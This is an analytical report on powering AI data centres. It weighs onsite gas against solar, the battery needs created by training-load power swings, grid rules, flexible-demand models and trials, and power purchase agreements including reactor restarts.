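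The comparison depends heavily on how long turbines take to arrive. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years for new turbines, and they draw on earlier estimates of about two years to permit and build a solar site. When they assumed that gas plants could open sooner, the solar design was the better option in only 55% of locations. That assumption may be closer to reality for developers who buy small machines, because Pandey and colleagues quoted waits of 18 to 36 months for aeroderivative turbines and 15 to 24 months for reciprocating engines in late 2025.

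The solar result also comes from a model, not from working sites. The modelled design distributes direct current across a campus at ±10,000 volts, with equipment that few data centres have used. It also needs a lot of land, which may rule it out near cities.

### Whether onsite gas is faster at scale

The IEA doubts that onsite gas will be faster than the grid for many sites, because turbines are scarce, permits and construction take time, and some regions have too little spare pipeline capacity. Pandey and colleagues report that an air permit can take a year or more even in Texas, where approvals are usually quick. Crews can install a small turbine in two to four weeks, but large combined-cycle plants can take more than two years to assemble after delivery.

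The first developers to use onsite power could avoid some of these waits by renting turbines on trailers, which saved one company several years. The number of turbines for rent is limited, so renting gets harder as more companies want them and may save later developers very little time.

Small units let an owner add turbines in stages as the servers arrive, but a turbine shortage can also take away this advantage. If the next turbine would take years to arrive, the owner may have to order all of them at the start and pay for machines that stand idle. The IEA warns that this would raise costs further. The levelised costs above leave out this effect because they assume a steady 70% load factor from the first day.

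SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about the speed of supply. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., June 2026) predicted that by 2028 onsite power would serve more than half of the data centres built in the United States each year. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, September 2026) reported that SemiAnalysis was tracking 75 GW of binding orders for onsite power equipment. SemiAnalysis sells data about this market, so it benefits from greater interest in onsite power.

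The orders are good evidence that developers are willing to pay for onsite power, and they weaken the case that most of the pipeline is speculative. They are weaker evidence of how soon the plants will run, since an order placed in 2026 may not lead to a working plant until the end of the decade. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas to be installed worldwide by 2030, enough to serve only 9 to 20 GW of demand after allowing for spare capacity equal to 30% to 70% of demand. With the same allowance, the 75 GW on order could eventually serve about 44 to 58 GW.

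## Load measurements: rapid power swings and the need for batteries

The cost calculations for onsite gas assume a steady load, but demand at a data centre that trains AI models may rise or fall by half the site's capacity within a second. Gas turbines can't follow such a swing, so a site that runs on them needs batteries or some other buffer. Grid operators are also starting to limit these swings at sites connected to the grid.

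### Why AI chips draw power in step

A single training job can use tens of thousands of AI chips, known as GPUs. Each GPU processes its own share of the data, and then they all exchange results to keep every copy of the model identical. No GPU can begin the next round until the exchange is complete. GPUs run near full power while they compute and can drop almost to idle power during the exchange, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI racks, puts the drop at 80% for NVIDIA's H100 chip.

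In an ordinary data centre, servers do unrelated tasks, so the changes in their power use mostly cancel out. If 10,000 servers each varied independently by about 1 kilowatt, their total would typically vary by about 100 kilowatts, because the variation in the total grows with the square root of the number of servers. If all 10,000 varied together, the total would vary by about 10 megawatts.

Denser racks make the swings harder to handle inside the building. If demand halves, a 13 kW rack from 2020 drops by 6.5 kW, a current 130 kW rack by 65 kW and an announced 600 kW rack by 300 kW. But 100 MW of GPUs working in step will swing by the same amount in any kind of rack, so density doesn't enlarge the swing of the whole site. That swing has grown because training sites have grown from under 10 MW to over 100 MW.

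### From 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second

Spencer and colleagues describe a case in which demand from one block of an AI training site rose from 6 to 30 MW in 0.25 seconds. They compare this with a typical aeroderivative gas turbine, which needs about five minutes to reach full output after starting and can then change its output by about half its capacity per minute.

For a 50 MW turbine that is already running, half its capacity per minute is 25 MW per minute. In 0.25 seconds it can add about 0.1 MW, while the load has risen by 24 MW. It needs 58 seconds to catch up. The gap shrinks steadily from 24 MW to zero over that time, so a battery would have to supply:

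$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 24\ \text{MW} \times 58\ \text{s} \approx 0.19\ \text{MWh}$$

That is 0.19 MWh. If the turbine were off, the battery would need to supply about 0.5 MWh with turbine output rising evenly over the five minutes, and up to 2 MWh with no output until the end.

Without a battery, the turbine and generator would supply the missing energy from their rotation and slow down. If their rotation stored the equivalent of two seconds of full output, the frequency of an isolated 60-hertz (Hz) system would fall to 57 Hz in about half a second. Under California ISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), draft rules from the state's main grid operator, data centres could disconnect below that frequency.

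Repeated swings need much less stored energy. If the block switched between 6 and 30 MW every half-second, the turbine could stay at the average of 18 MW while a buffer supplied the extra 12 MW for half a second and then recharged. The buffer would supply 1.7 kilowatt-hours per cycle, less than a hundredth of what a lasting rise requires.

### How typical the measured case is

The IEA takes the case from a 2025 guide by the engineering firm Elevate Energy Consulting. It does not name the site or say how often such jumps happened there. Other measurements confirm that the power draw of large training jobs swings. Choukse and colleagues recorded one job on H100 racks and found that most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second.

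*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports Meta's measurements from a much larger system, a 150 MW data centre with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips. The data centre's power swings were large enough that Meta wrote software to suppress them. Different racks peaked a few milliseconds apart, which softens the fastest changes but makes almost no difference to a swing that lasts a second.

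Some training runs draw steadier power. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) reports a run in which power stayed consistent while the model trained and dropped quickly only when the system saved its progress. How often a site's power swings therefore depends partly on how engineers organise the work, particularly on whether the GPUs can keep computing while they exchange data.

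Sources agree less about inference, the use of a finished model. The IEA says that both training and inference cause large swings. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says that inference does not create similar patterns, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) predicts smaller swings because fewer servers work in sync. The published measurements come from training, so the IEA's claim that AI data centres have repeated swings of more than 50% of rated capacity is well supported only for training sites.

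Many studies of the effect on grids don't use measurements of whole sites. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025), for example, builds up a data centre's load from readings of individual GPUs. This is reasonable for a single large job, but it would exaggerate the swings of a site that runs many jobs at once.

Swings may also be more common than the few documented cases suggest, because ordinary monitoring can miss them. The power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second, and Meta logs the result every few seconds. A quarter-second jump would look much more gradual in this log, and a brief dip might not appear. To check the readings, Meta's engineers had to connect an oscilloscope to a rack, which they say is impractical across a whole fleet.

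### What swings can do to a grid

A small regular push can build up a large oscillation if it comes at a system's natural frequency. Choukse and colleagues list the frequencies at which parts of a power system tend to oscillate:

| Frequency | What oscillates |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Distant parts of the grid, against each other along long transmission lines |
| About 1 to 2.5 Hz | Neighbouring power plants, or units within one plant |
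| About 7 Hz to over 100 Hz | Sections of a turbine's shaft, twisting against each other |

The measured swings, between 0.2 and 3 Hz, overlap with the first two ranges. The paper also warns that turbine shafts could break, but by its own figures shafts respond only to faster swings. Those may exist, since *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* describes ripples of 5 to 30 Hz within the computing phase. The risk to shafts is therefore plausible but less well documented than the risk of oscillations across the grid.

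In January 2019 an unstable gas-fired unit in Florida set off grid oscillations with a driving force of about 200 MW. They stopped only when the unit went offline, but caused no serious disruption. A 1 GW training site whose power demand swung by half its capacity would produce a driving force more than twice as large. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) models this risk and warns of severe oscillations in future grids where data centres make up a very large share of demand.

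The best-documented disturbances involving data centres happened in northern Virginia, where 1,500 MW of data centre load dropped off the grid in July 2024 and 1,800 MW in February 2025. Thomas, Quint and Baker (2025), in *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections*, attribute both events to uncoordinated protection systems, which disconnected dozens of sites. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on designing data centres and grids together, instead presents the 2024 event as an example of load changing faster than the grid can respond. The events show how suddenly a cluster of data centres can disconnect, but they are not evidence of harm from training swings.

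### What grid operators require

California ISO's June 2026 draft covers large computing sites of every kind. It would limit changes in a site's demand to an average of 20 MW per minute over ten minutes. At that rate, a 1 GW data centre would need 50 minutes to go from zero to full load.

This limit would not prevent the jump from 6 to 30 MW, because a rise of 24 MW averages only 2.4 MW per minute over ten minutes, however fast it happens. California ISO is therefore working on separate limits for slow and fast cycling, but had not finished them in June.

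Other parts of the draft would address the problem seen in Virginia by requiring data centres to stay connected through brief voltage drops and return to at least 90% of their earlier demand within three seconds of the voltage recovering. Texas requires recovery within two seconds, and Alberta's default is one second.

The limits a utility sets on power swings determine how much storage a site needs. Choukse and colleagues describe utilities that limit how fast demand may change, how far it may vary in the short term and how much of the variation may fall within a critical frequency range, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz. Equipment that meets one utility's limits may not meet a stricter one's.

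In *Large Load Performance Requirements*, a review for the Energy Systems Integration Group, Rashwan and Meridji (2026) urge grid operators to set rules for large loads now. The industry found it costly and technically difficult to apply new requirements to wind and solar plants already running. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, aims to finish the first phase of its standards for computing loads by the end of 2026.

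### Storage from milliseconds to hours

Different power swings need different kinds of storage, because the fastest ones require a lot of power but little energy, while longer ones require more of both.

| Layer | Timescale | Main use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitors in servers and racks | Milliseconds to about a second | Absorbing the fastest swings | Store little energy for their size |
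| Rack batteries | Seconds to minutes | Smoothing demand and covering short outages | Space and cost in every rack |
| Backup supplies (UPS) | Minutes | Carrying the site until generators start | Usually not meant for constant cycling |
| Large battery systems | Minutes to hours | Supporting turbines and the grid | Controlling them quickly enough |

A swing every second means 86,400 cycles a day, which would wear out a battery much faster than occasional backup use. Capacitors tolerate frequent cycling with little damage, so they can absorb the fastest swings and protect the batteries from that wear. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of storage options, notes that capacitors cannot replace rack batteries because they can't supply power for minutes at a time.

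Choukse and colleagues favour storage in the rack. It protects all the equipment between the rack and the grid from the swings, and one failure affects only a small part of the site. But enough rack storage to cover the start and end of a whole job would be expensive, take up a lot of space and sit mostly unused.

*EasyRider* describes rack hardware that spreads a sudden change in power draw over 30 seconds or more. That helps a great deal, but a 24 MW rise over 30 seconds is still 48 MW per minute. One 50 MW turbine could not increase its output that fast, and two running together could only just do so.

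Large battery systems can cover the rest. They can also replace missing power while a turbine starts, or give the grid some flexibility. Data centres worldwide had about 5 GW of these systems in 2025, in addition to their backup supplies, according to the IEA. However, designing a control system that uses them to smooth fast swings well is still an open challenge, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026).

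### Running chips on useless work

Operators can also smooth demand by giving GPUs pointless calculations whenever the real work pauses. Meta's software does this continuously and can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. It runs fewer of these calculations when it detects that they are slowing the real job. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the power swings during training and reduced performance by less than 3%. Choukse and colleagues built a similar system, Firefly, which reduced performance by less than 5% but needed a lot of processor time to check each GPU's activity every millisecond.

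NVIDIA has built another version into the GB200, which lets an operator set a minimum power level and limit how quickly the chip's demand rises or falls. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues based on a real training job, setting the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%.

For a job that averages 100 MW all year, that would waste about 92,000 MWh. At $60 per MWh, the wasted electricity would cost $5.5 million, which is small compared with the $4 billion to $5 billion cost of a 100 MW AI data centre. Lost computing may matter more. Cleanview and SemiAnalysis estimate annual revenue of $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, so a 3% loss of performance would cost a 100 MW site $30 million to $36 million a year.

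The wasted power is drawn between peaks, so it doesn't require a larger grid connection. But it makes a site with its own turbines burn more gas. A site that instead stores energy between peaks can use that energy to lower its peaks.

The GB200 feature also can't meet every utility's limits. Its minimum is at most 90% of rated power, while brief peaks can reach 110%, so power can still vary by 20% of the rated level. A utility that allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW would need tighter smoothing. Estimates of how long the feature lasts also differ. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* gives one to two years, depending on use, for the smoothing built into some newer NVIDIA racks. Oracle gave this estimate while explaining why it had chosen its own software.

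Choukse and colleagues recommend using GPU controls to handle the start and end of a job and rack storage to absorb the repeated swings. NVIDIA's newer GB300 racks already combine a power cap, energy storage and deliberate burning of power, according to the company's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*.

### The copper saved by 800-volt direct current

The planned move to 800 volts saves copper because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. A 600-kilowatt rack, for example, draws 1,500 amperes at 400 volts of direct current but only 750 at 800 volts. The heat lost in a cable is

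$$P_{\text{loss}} = I^2 R$$

where $I$ is the current and $R$ the cable's resistance. Halving the current cuts the loss to a quarter. A cable with a quarter of the copper has four times the resistance, which brings the loss back to where it started. This is the fourfold saving that the IEA gives.

The saving is somewhat smaller for a site that now uses three-phase alternating current at 400 volts, as is usual for large equipment. Replacing three conductors with two, at the same total loss, cuts the copper needed to about a third. A thinner cable also gets hotter for the same loss, so designers may need more copper than this calculation suggests.

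Batteries and capacitors also work on direct current, so the new design makes them easier to connect. Solid-state transformers could convert the grid's supply to direct current, but they are immature. Today's designs often have a lower peak efficiency than the best conventional transformers and need more cooling. The IEA expects 400-volt alternating current to remain in use even at some AI sites, so the change will probably be gradual.

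### The record battery deal

The IEA says that in the months before its April report, a data centre operator agreed to the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the size of the previous record. The IEA does not name the companies, but the deal is probably Google's February 2026 agreement with the utility Xcel Energy in Minnesota, which includes a 300 MW iron-air battery from the American company Form Energy.

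That battery is designed to run for 100 hours, giving it a capacity of 30 GWh. This is more than 150,000 times the energy needed to cover the rise from 6 to 30 MW while a turbine ramps up. Such batteries are meant to supply power through several days of little wind or sun, and a data centre connected to one would still need faster storage for its power swings.

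## Flexible demand: system models and field trials

A data centre that can do without some of its grid power for a few hours a year may not have to wait for new power plants or lines. Utilities build for the highest demand they expect, which may come on only a few very hot or cold days, and much of their equipment is idle the rest of the time. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) found that average demand in 22 large US grid regions was 43% to 61% of the peak.

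Suppose a grid can serve 100 GW, and demand is usually about 70 GW but reaches 97 GW in the hottest hour of the year. Data centres that add a steady 5 GW would raise that peak to 102 GW. The utility would then need another 2 GW of capacity for that hour, unless the data centres could cut their use by 2 GW. If they could, they would help to pay for existing equipment all year without requiring more. This matters because capital costs make up around 40% to 60% of the total cost of an electricity system, according to the IEA.

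### How a non-firm connection works

With a firm connection, the grid operator plans to supply a customer's full load at any time, even if a power line or plant fails. A non-firm connection lacks that guarantee. In Great Britain, the operator can cut a non-firm customer's supply by up to 100% during faults, outages and periods of high load, typically without paying for it, according to *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026). Customers with either type of connection can separately sell reductions in their load to the operator.

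A connection study normally lists every upgrade needed for the worst conditions. If the customer agrees to draw less power from the grid in those conditions, the utility can postpone or omit some upgrades and connect the customer sooner. Some customers accept cuts only until the utility finishes the upgrades, then move to firm service.

The grid operator must be able to rely on the cut as it would on a transformer, because a data centre that ignores the instruction could overload the line. The agreement therefore needs to state how much notice the site will get, how far and how fast it must cut its load, for how long, and how many times a year.

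Texas began an interim process in 2022 that allowed large users to ask to be studied as flexible loads, which could get them more megawatts. In California, the utility PG&E offers quicker connections through its Flex Connect programme. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a federal order in December 2025 led some US grid operators to revise their rules on non-firm service. BloombergNEF concludes that non-firm connections can be faster, but, as with most queue reforms, there is little evidence yet of how much time they save.

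### How much load could fit

The IEA's 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, finds that existing electricity systems have room for all the data centre capacity the agency expects to come online through 2035, provided data centres are flexible in 0.1% to 1% of hours, or between 9 and 88 hours a year. The April 2026 report repeats this result without the method, and does not state how much data centres would have to cut demand or whether local lines could carry the load.

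The Duke study is more explicit. Norris and colleagues took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for regions that cover 95% of peak demand in the continental United States. For each region, they treated the highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most the system could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any excess over the limit as energy the new load would have to give up:

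$$\text{share of energy cut} = \frac{\sum_{h} \max(0,\ D_h + L - T)}{8760 \times L}$$

Here $D_h$ is existing demand in hour $h$, $L$ is the new load and $T$ is the seasonal limit. They increased $L$ until the share, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen level.

| Share of new load's energy cut | Hours a year with a cut | Average length of a cut | Room in the US | Room in Texas | Room in PJM |
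|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 85 | 1.7 hours | 76 GW | 6.5 GW | 13.3 GW |
| 0.5% | 177 | 2.1 hours | 98 GW | 10.0 GW | 17.8 GW |
| 1% | 366 | 2.5 hours | 126 GW | 14.7 GW | 23.6 GW |

The IEA's percentages are shares of hours, while the Duke study's are shares of energy. Most cuts are partial, so they make up a smaller share of energy than of hours. The IEA's upper figure of 88 hours is therefore closest to the Duke case with 85 hours and 76 GW, even though that case is labelled 0.25%.

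In that case, the average cut is about 26% of the new load, but the new load would have to fall by more than a quarter in 35 of the 85 hours and by more than half in 12 of them. If everyone else's demand returned to its record, the new load would have to stop drawing power from the grid entirely, because the method doesn't allow total demand above the record.

Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025) write in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* that cutting power by roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW. This resembles the Duke case, with 98 GW and 177 hours, but there 25% is only the average cut. A fixed 25% cut would be too small in 71 of the 177 hours, which supporters of flexible demand sometimes miss.

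### Local lines and other assumptions

The Duke study's biggest gap is that it ignores transmission limits within each region, treating power as if it could flow freely from any plant to any customer. A new data centre could keep regional demand below its record and still overload the line to its suburb, perhaps at a time when the region has plenty of power. Norris and colleagues say the results don't show how much load could connect without expanding the network.

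The study also leaves out limits on how quickly power plants can start up or change output. It assumes that the hours of highest demand are the riskiest, which is becoming less true as grids add solar and wind. A region with a lot of solar power may be most at risk after sunset, when demand has already begun to fall.

Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The study leaves out the reserve capacity that utilities keep above their highest past demand, and it assumes that data centres draw full power in every hour, which real ones don't.

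These models are therefore better evidence about the shortage of power plants than about the shortage of lines. Flexible demand could let a region postpone buying gas turbines, but a developer waiting for a substation needs a study of that part of the network. If the IEA's model also leaves out local lines, its result has the same weakness.

Even without that problem, the grid's room for new flexible load is small compared with some queues. The Duke estimate for Texas is at most 14.7 GW in the table's cases, about a third of the load that would be added if only a tenth of the state's queue were built.

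The benefits are smaller in a European model. The German think tank Agora Energiewende (2026), working with the consultancy Deloitte, modelled a rule requiring data centres to be flexible for about 120 hours a year. It estimates that by 2035 the rule would make 4 GW of thermal power plants unnecessary and save €500 million a year. The rule would affect 0.6% of data centres' total electricity use, spread over 1.5% of hours, which implies an average cut of 40% during those hours.

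### Batteries, cooling and computing

A data centre can reduce its grid demand without changing its computing by switching to onsite batteries or generators. The average cuts in the Duke study are short enough for batteries. A battery would have to supply about 0.44 gigawatt-hours (GWh) to reduce a 1 GW site's grid demand by 26% for 1.7 hours, and 4 GWh to replace the grid for four hours. Many sites already have diesel generators, but pollution rules often limit how long they may run.

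Reducing cooling saves less power. At a power usage effectiveness of 1.2, everything except the computers uses about 17% of the site's power. Switching all of it off would save less than the average cut in the Duke study, and the servers would overheat long before that point.

The remaining option is to change the computing itself. Software can lower the power limit on each chip, pause a job after saving its progress, or send work to another site. The IEA considers this the hardest source of flexibility to use, for several reasons:

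- A co-location provider may not know what its tenants' servers are doing, so it can't tell which jobs could wait.
- Contracts with customers may carry heavy penalties for interruptions.
- Electricity is a small part of a data centre's costs, so the owner loses more from idle chips than it saves on power.

Cleanview and SemiAnalysis estimate that an AI data centre earns $10 million to $12 million in annual revenue per megawatt, which works out to about $1,100 to $1,400 per megawatt-hour. Cheap US grid power costs about $60 per megawatt-hour, so a utility would have to pay around 20 times the price of electricity to make up for lost computing.

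An earlier connection is worth far more to a developer than the revenue it would lose by cutting demand. A data centre that shut down completely for 88 hours a year would lose about $100,000 to $120,000 in revenue per megawatt, or 1% of the year's total. Opening a year sooner would bring in a hundred times as much. This supports the IEA's view that faster connections will attract more data centres to flexible demand than payments for cutting demand will. But the developer benefits at the start and loses revenue every year afterwards, so the utility needs a contract it can enforce.

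### What the field trials achieved

The best-documented trials of flexible AI computing used Conductor, software from the American company Emerald AI. Conductor receives a request from the grid, predicts how each computing job will respond to a lower power limit or a pause, and selects which jobs to slow down.

| Trial | Equipment | Result | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 NVIDIA A100 chips, about 100 kW at full power | 25% less power | 3 hours |
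| London, December 2025 | 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra chips, 130 kW | 10% to 40% less power | 2 to 10 hours |
| Virginia to Chicago, reported in June 2026 | Two clusters of 80 NVIDIA H100 chips, 60 kW each | About 10% of AI requests moved | 3 hours |

In Phoenix, Colangelo and colleagues labelled each job by how much it could slow down: not at all, or by up to 10%, 25% or 50%. During the local utilities' peak hours, the cluster reduced its power over 15 minutes, held the cut, then raised its power gradually to avoid a new spike. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within its limit.

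The London trial was more demanding. National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, and EPRI sent 22 requests over five days, some without warning. One request simulated the sudden loss of two power plants in August 2019, which caused power cuts for about 1.1 million customers. The cluster cut its power use by 30% within 40 seconds. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius reported that the most important jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance in a longer test. The software met all of the more than 200 power targets without advance information on when jobs would start or finish.

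The third trial moved inference to another site, because users' requests can't wait until evening. Williams and colleagues limited the power of the Virginia cluster, and software sent some requests to Chicago instead. The first word of an answer from Virginia took about 30 milliseconds longer on average, which few users would notice. Power use in Chicago rose by 3.1 kW. The requests came from a testing tool that simulated users, although Williams and colleagues also call them live traffic.

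The trials show that the software can control power precisely, but they are weaker evidence of how much flexibility a commercial data centre would offer. The London cluster was less than one seven-thousandth the size of a 1 GW site, and a full site would also have to coordinate its cooling and electrical equipment. The organisers chose the jobs, and no paying customer had to accept a delay. In the four mixes of jobs tested in Phoenix, between 56% and 100% of the servers ran work that could be slowed down.

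Emerald AI sells the software and led all of the trials, with partners that included NVIDIA and EPRI. Varun Sivaram of Emerald AI co-wrote both trial papers, and Spencer and colleagues list him as a reviewer of the IEA report. His company gains if regulators believe data centres can be flexible. However, the IEA's model result can't depend on these trials, because the IEA published it in April 2025, before the first trial.

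### Ember's 3%

In October 2026 the energy think tank Ember was far less hopeful about flexible computing. Its statement *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention but only 3% of global capacity* estimates that about 3% of the world's data centre capacity will be able to shift its demand by 2030. About 87% will run cloud services, company software and AI inference, which have to respond to users immediately. In seven of the nine markets Ember examined, shifting computing would lower peak demand by less than 0.6%.

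The 3% is consistent with the Phoenix result, a 25% power cut on a cluster where most of the work was flexible. If 87% of capacity can't shift, the other 13% is mostly AI training, and 3% of the total is a little under a quarter of that 13%. Ember estimated how much of the world's capacity resembles the flexible clusters whose power reductions the trials measured.

Ember's *Data centres for grids* treats inference as hard to move, but the Virginia trial moved some of it with little effect on users. However, the trial moved only a few kilowatts of work and needed spare chips in Chicago. While AI chips are scarce, few companies will keep many idle. Ember's estimate is uncertain too, because data on what data centres run are limited and it relies on assumptions from other studies.

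Ember's result doesn't contradict the IEA and Duke models either. Those models estimate how much new load would fit if data centres could draw less power from the grid by any means, including batteries and generators, while Ember's 3% covers only computing. Its 0.6% figure also looks small because it compares the cut with the whole region's peak. If data centres accounted for 10% of a region's peak and cut their use by 5%, the peak would fall by only 0.5%, but that could still be enough to connect one more site.

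Ember's estimate implies that software alone could not provide the flexibility the models require. The Duke case with 76 GW of new load needs an average cut of about 20 GW. If 3% of the new load could shift its computing, that would provide about 2 GW. New American data centres may do more training than the world average, but they would have to do far more training to close the gap. Most of the flexibility would have to come from onsite equipment.

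Ember's example of two very large Texas sites, Stargate Abilene and Comanche Circle, supports the same conclusion. Their planned capacity is 5.6 GW. According to EcoPortal's Spanish-language summary, *La autogeneración de energía en centros de datos reducirá un 2 %* (2026), shifting their computing would cut grid demand by about 0.55 GW, or 0.4% of the peak that ERCOT projects for 2030. Switching to their own generators would cut it by up to 2.7 GW, or 2%.

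That relief can come only from sites that would otherwise draw power from the grid at the peak, which excludes a data centre that runs on its own gas plant all year. Developers have announced 40 GW of onsite generation for data centres in Texas, according to EcoPortal's *Ember señala que solo el 3 % de la capacidad* (2026), and much of it may be meant as the main supply. A gas plant that backs up a grid-connected site for 88 hours a year would burn about 1% of the fuel it would use running constantly, but the developer would still have to get the turbines.

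## Power purchase agreements: renewables, existing reactors and geothermal

A power purchase agreement (PPA) commits a company to pay for a particular plant's output. Unlike onsite generators and flexible demand, it does not reduce what a data centre draws from the grid, so it eases a power shortage only if the plant produces electricity that it would not have produced otherwise.

### How a PPA works

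Suppose a technology company and a wind farm developer agree on a price of $50 per megawatt-hour for 15 years. In a common form of the contract, the developer sells the electricity on the open market, and the two sides settle the difference between the market price and $50. When the market price is $40, the company pays the developer $10 per megawatt-hour, and when it is $65, the developer pays the company $15. The developer earns $50 either way, so banks are more willing to lend it the money to build the wind farm.

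The data centre runs on whatever the local grid supplies. Spencer and colleagues point out that this is often gas or coal power, because the contracted plant may not be generating when the servers need electricity. A company can truthfully report buying as much renewable electricity as it used in a year, even if its servers ran on gas every evening.

A PPA doesn't normally get a data centre connected sooner. A developer in northern Virginia that has bought wind power from Texas still has to wait for its substation. The exceptions are places such as Ireland, where new data centres must show that they are adding renewable supply.

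### Annual and hourly matching

Most companies compare the electricity they buy with the electricity they use over a whole year. Under hourly matching, a surplus at noon can't make up for a shortage at midnight. The matched share is

$$\text{share matched} = \frac{\sum_{h} \min(D_h,\ G_h)}{\sum_{h} D_h}$$

where $D_h$ is the data centre's use in hour $h$ and $G_h$ is the supply under contract in that hour, including any power from batteries.

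Take a data centre that draws a steady 100 MW, or 2,400 MWh a day. Its owner contracts with a solar farm that produces 300 MW for eight hours and nothing for the other sixteen, which also comes to 2,400 MWh. If every day were the same and batteries lost no energy, the results would be:

| Supply under contract | Matched over the year | Matched hour by hour |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm alone | 100% | 33% |
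| Solar farm and 1,120 MWh of batteries | 100% | 80% |
| Solar farm and 1,600 MWh of batteries | 100% | 100% |

Real weather makes the last 20% much harder. If clouds halved the farm's output for a day, the owner would need another 1,200 MWh from storage, and those extra batteries would sit idle on most other days. Adding wind power helps because wind often blows at night.

The IEA finds that a mix of wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80% of demand hour by hour for about the same cost as annual matching. Getting close to 100% usually costs more, but it leaves the buyer less exposed to the market in its most expensive hours, such as windless evenings. Google and Microsoft aim to match their electricity use hourly with low-emissions supply by 2030.

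Even with 80% hourly matching, a data centre with a steady 1 GW load would draw about 1.75 TWh a year from other sources on the grid. Hourly matching also doesn't ensure that the power can reach the data centre, since a wind farm may generate at the right time but be on the other side of an overloaded transmission line.

### Renewable contracts in 2025

Technology companies signed about 40% of the world's corporate PPAs for renewables in 2025. The agreements for data centres that year covered more than 40 TWh, which appears to be annual output. The volumes in this table for the United States and the rest of the world are calculated from the IEA's percentages.

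| Region | Volume signed for data centres in 2025 | Data centres' share of corporate renewable PPAs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 16 TWh | About 65% over five years |
| Europe | Nearly 15 TWh | More than 30% |
| Rest of the world | About 10 TWh | About 20% |

Europe's volume has grown tenfold since 2021, when it was about 1.5 TWh. By 2027, the IEA expects renewable PPAs to equal half the electricity used by commercial data centres, up from less than a fifth in 2021. (Commercial data centres are hyperscale and co-location sites, so this leaves out the servers that other companies run for themselves.)

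If every contract signed in 2025 led to a new wind or solar farm, those farms would produce a little over half of the roughly 70 TWh that data centres added to demand that year, and many would open only years later. Some of the contracts may be with existing farms, and the IEA's totals don't separate these from new ones. A developer might also have built a new farm without the contract and sold its output to someone else.

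The IEA's totals come from commercial databases of contracts, from S&P Global for renewables and BloombergNEF for nuclear and geothermal power. A company that fixes a price for 15 or 20 years expects to need the electricity, or at least wants credit for buying it, so these databases are good evidence of intent. They are poor evidence of physical supply, however, because an entry for 100 MW of solar power doesn't show whether the electricity can reach the buyer's data centre or how much of it arrives when the servers need it.

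### Firm contracts with existing reactors

Reactors run day and night, so a contract with one can cover the hours when solar power is unavailable. From 2024 to the first quarter of 2026, AI-related companies signed PPAs for 7.1 GW from existing nuclear plants. At 90% of full output, that capacity would generate about 56 TWh a year.

Most of these agreements are firm, meaning they bind the buyer, usually for up to 25 years. Kauf charts them separately from conditional agreements, which are mostly for small modular reactors. According to Spencer and colleagues, most have also passed a final investment decision, when the owner commits its money.

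But a firm contract does not necessarily add to the electricity supply. The IEA's 7.1 GW includes both agreements to restart, upgrade or extend the life of plants and agreements to buy what a plant already produces. The table shows two of the best-known deals and two signed too late for the IEA's count.

| Buyer and plant | Capacity | Effect on supply | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Three Mile Island | About 835 MW | Brings back a closed reactor | Restart planned for 2027 |
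| Amazon, Susquehanna | Up to 1,920 MW | Reassigns existing output | Contract in force |
| Amazon, Calvert Cliffs | 190 MW | Adds capacity and extends the plant's life | Signed by the end of September |
| Google, 11 reactors in PJM | 890 MW | Adds capacity | Signed by early October |

The restart and the upgrades would add about 1.9 GW between them, almost exactly what the Susquehanna contract could reassign.

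### The Three Mile Island restart

In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, if Constellation, the largest nuclear operator in the United States, restarted it. Its owner had closed the reactor in 2019 because it was losing money. The other reactor, Unit 2, partly melted down in 1979 and never ran again. Constellation has renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center.

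The reactor is not yet generating electricity. In June, Acharya reported that Constellation aimed to start generation before the end of 2027 (*Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026). In September, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy found that the restart would have no significant environmental impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026).

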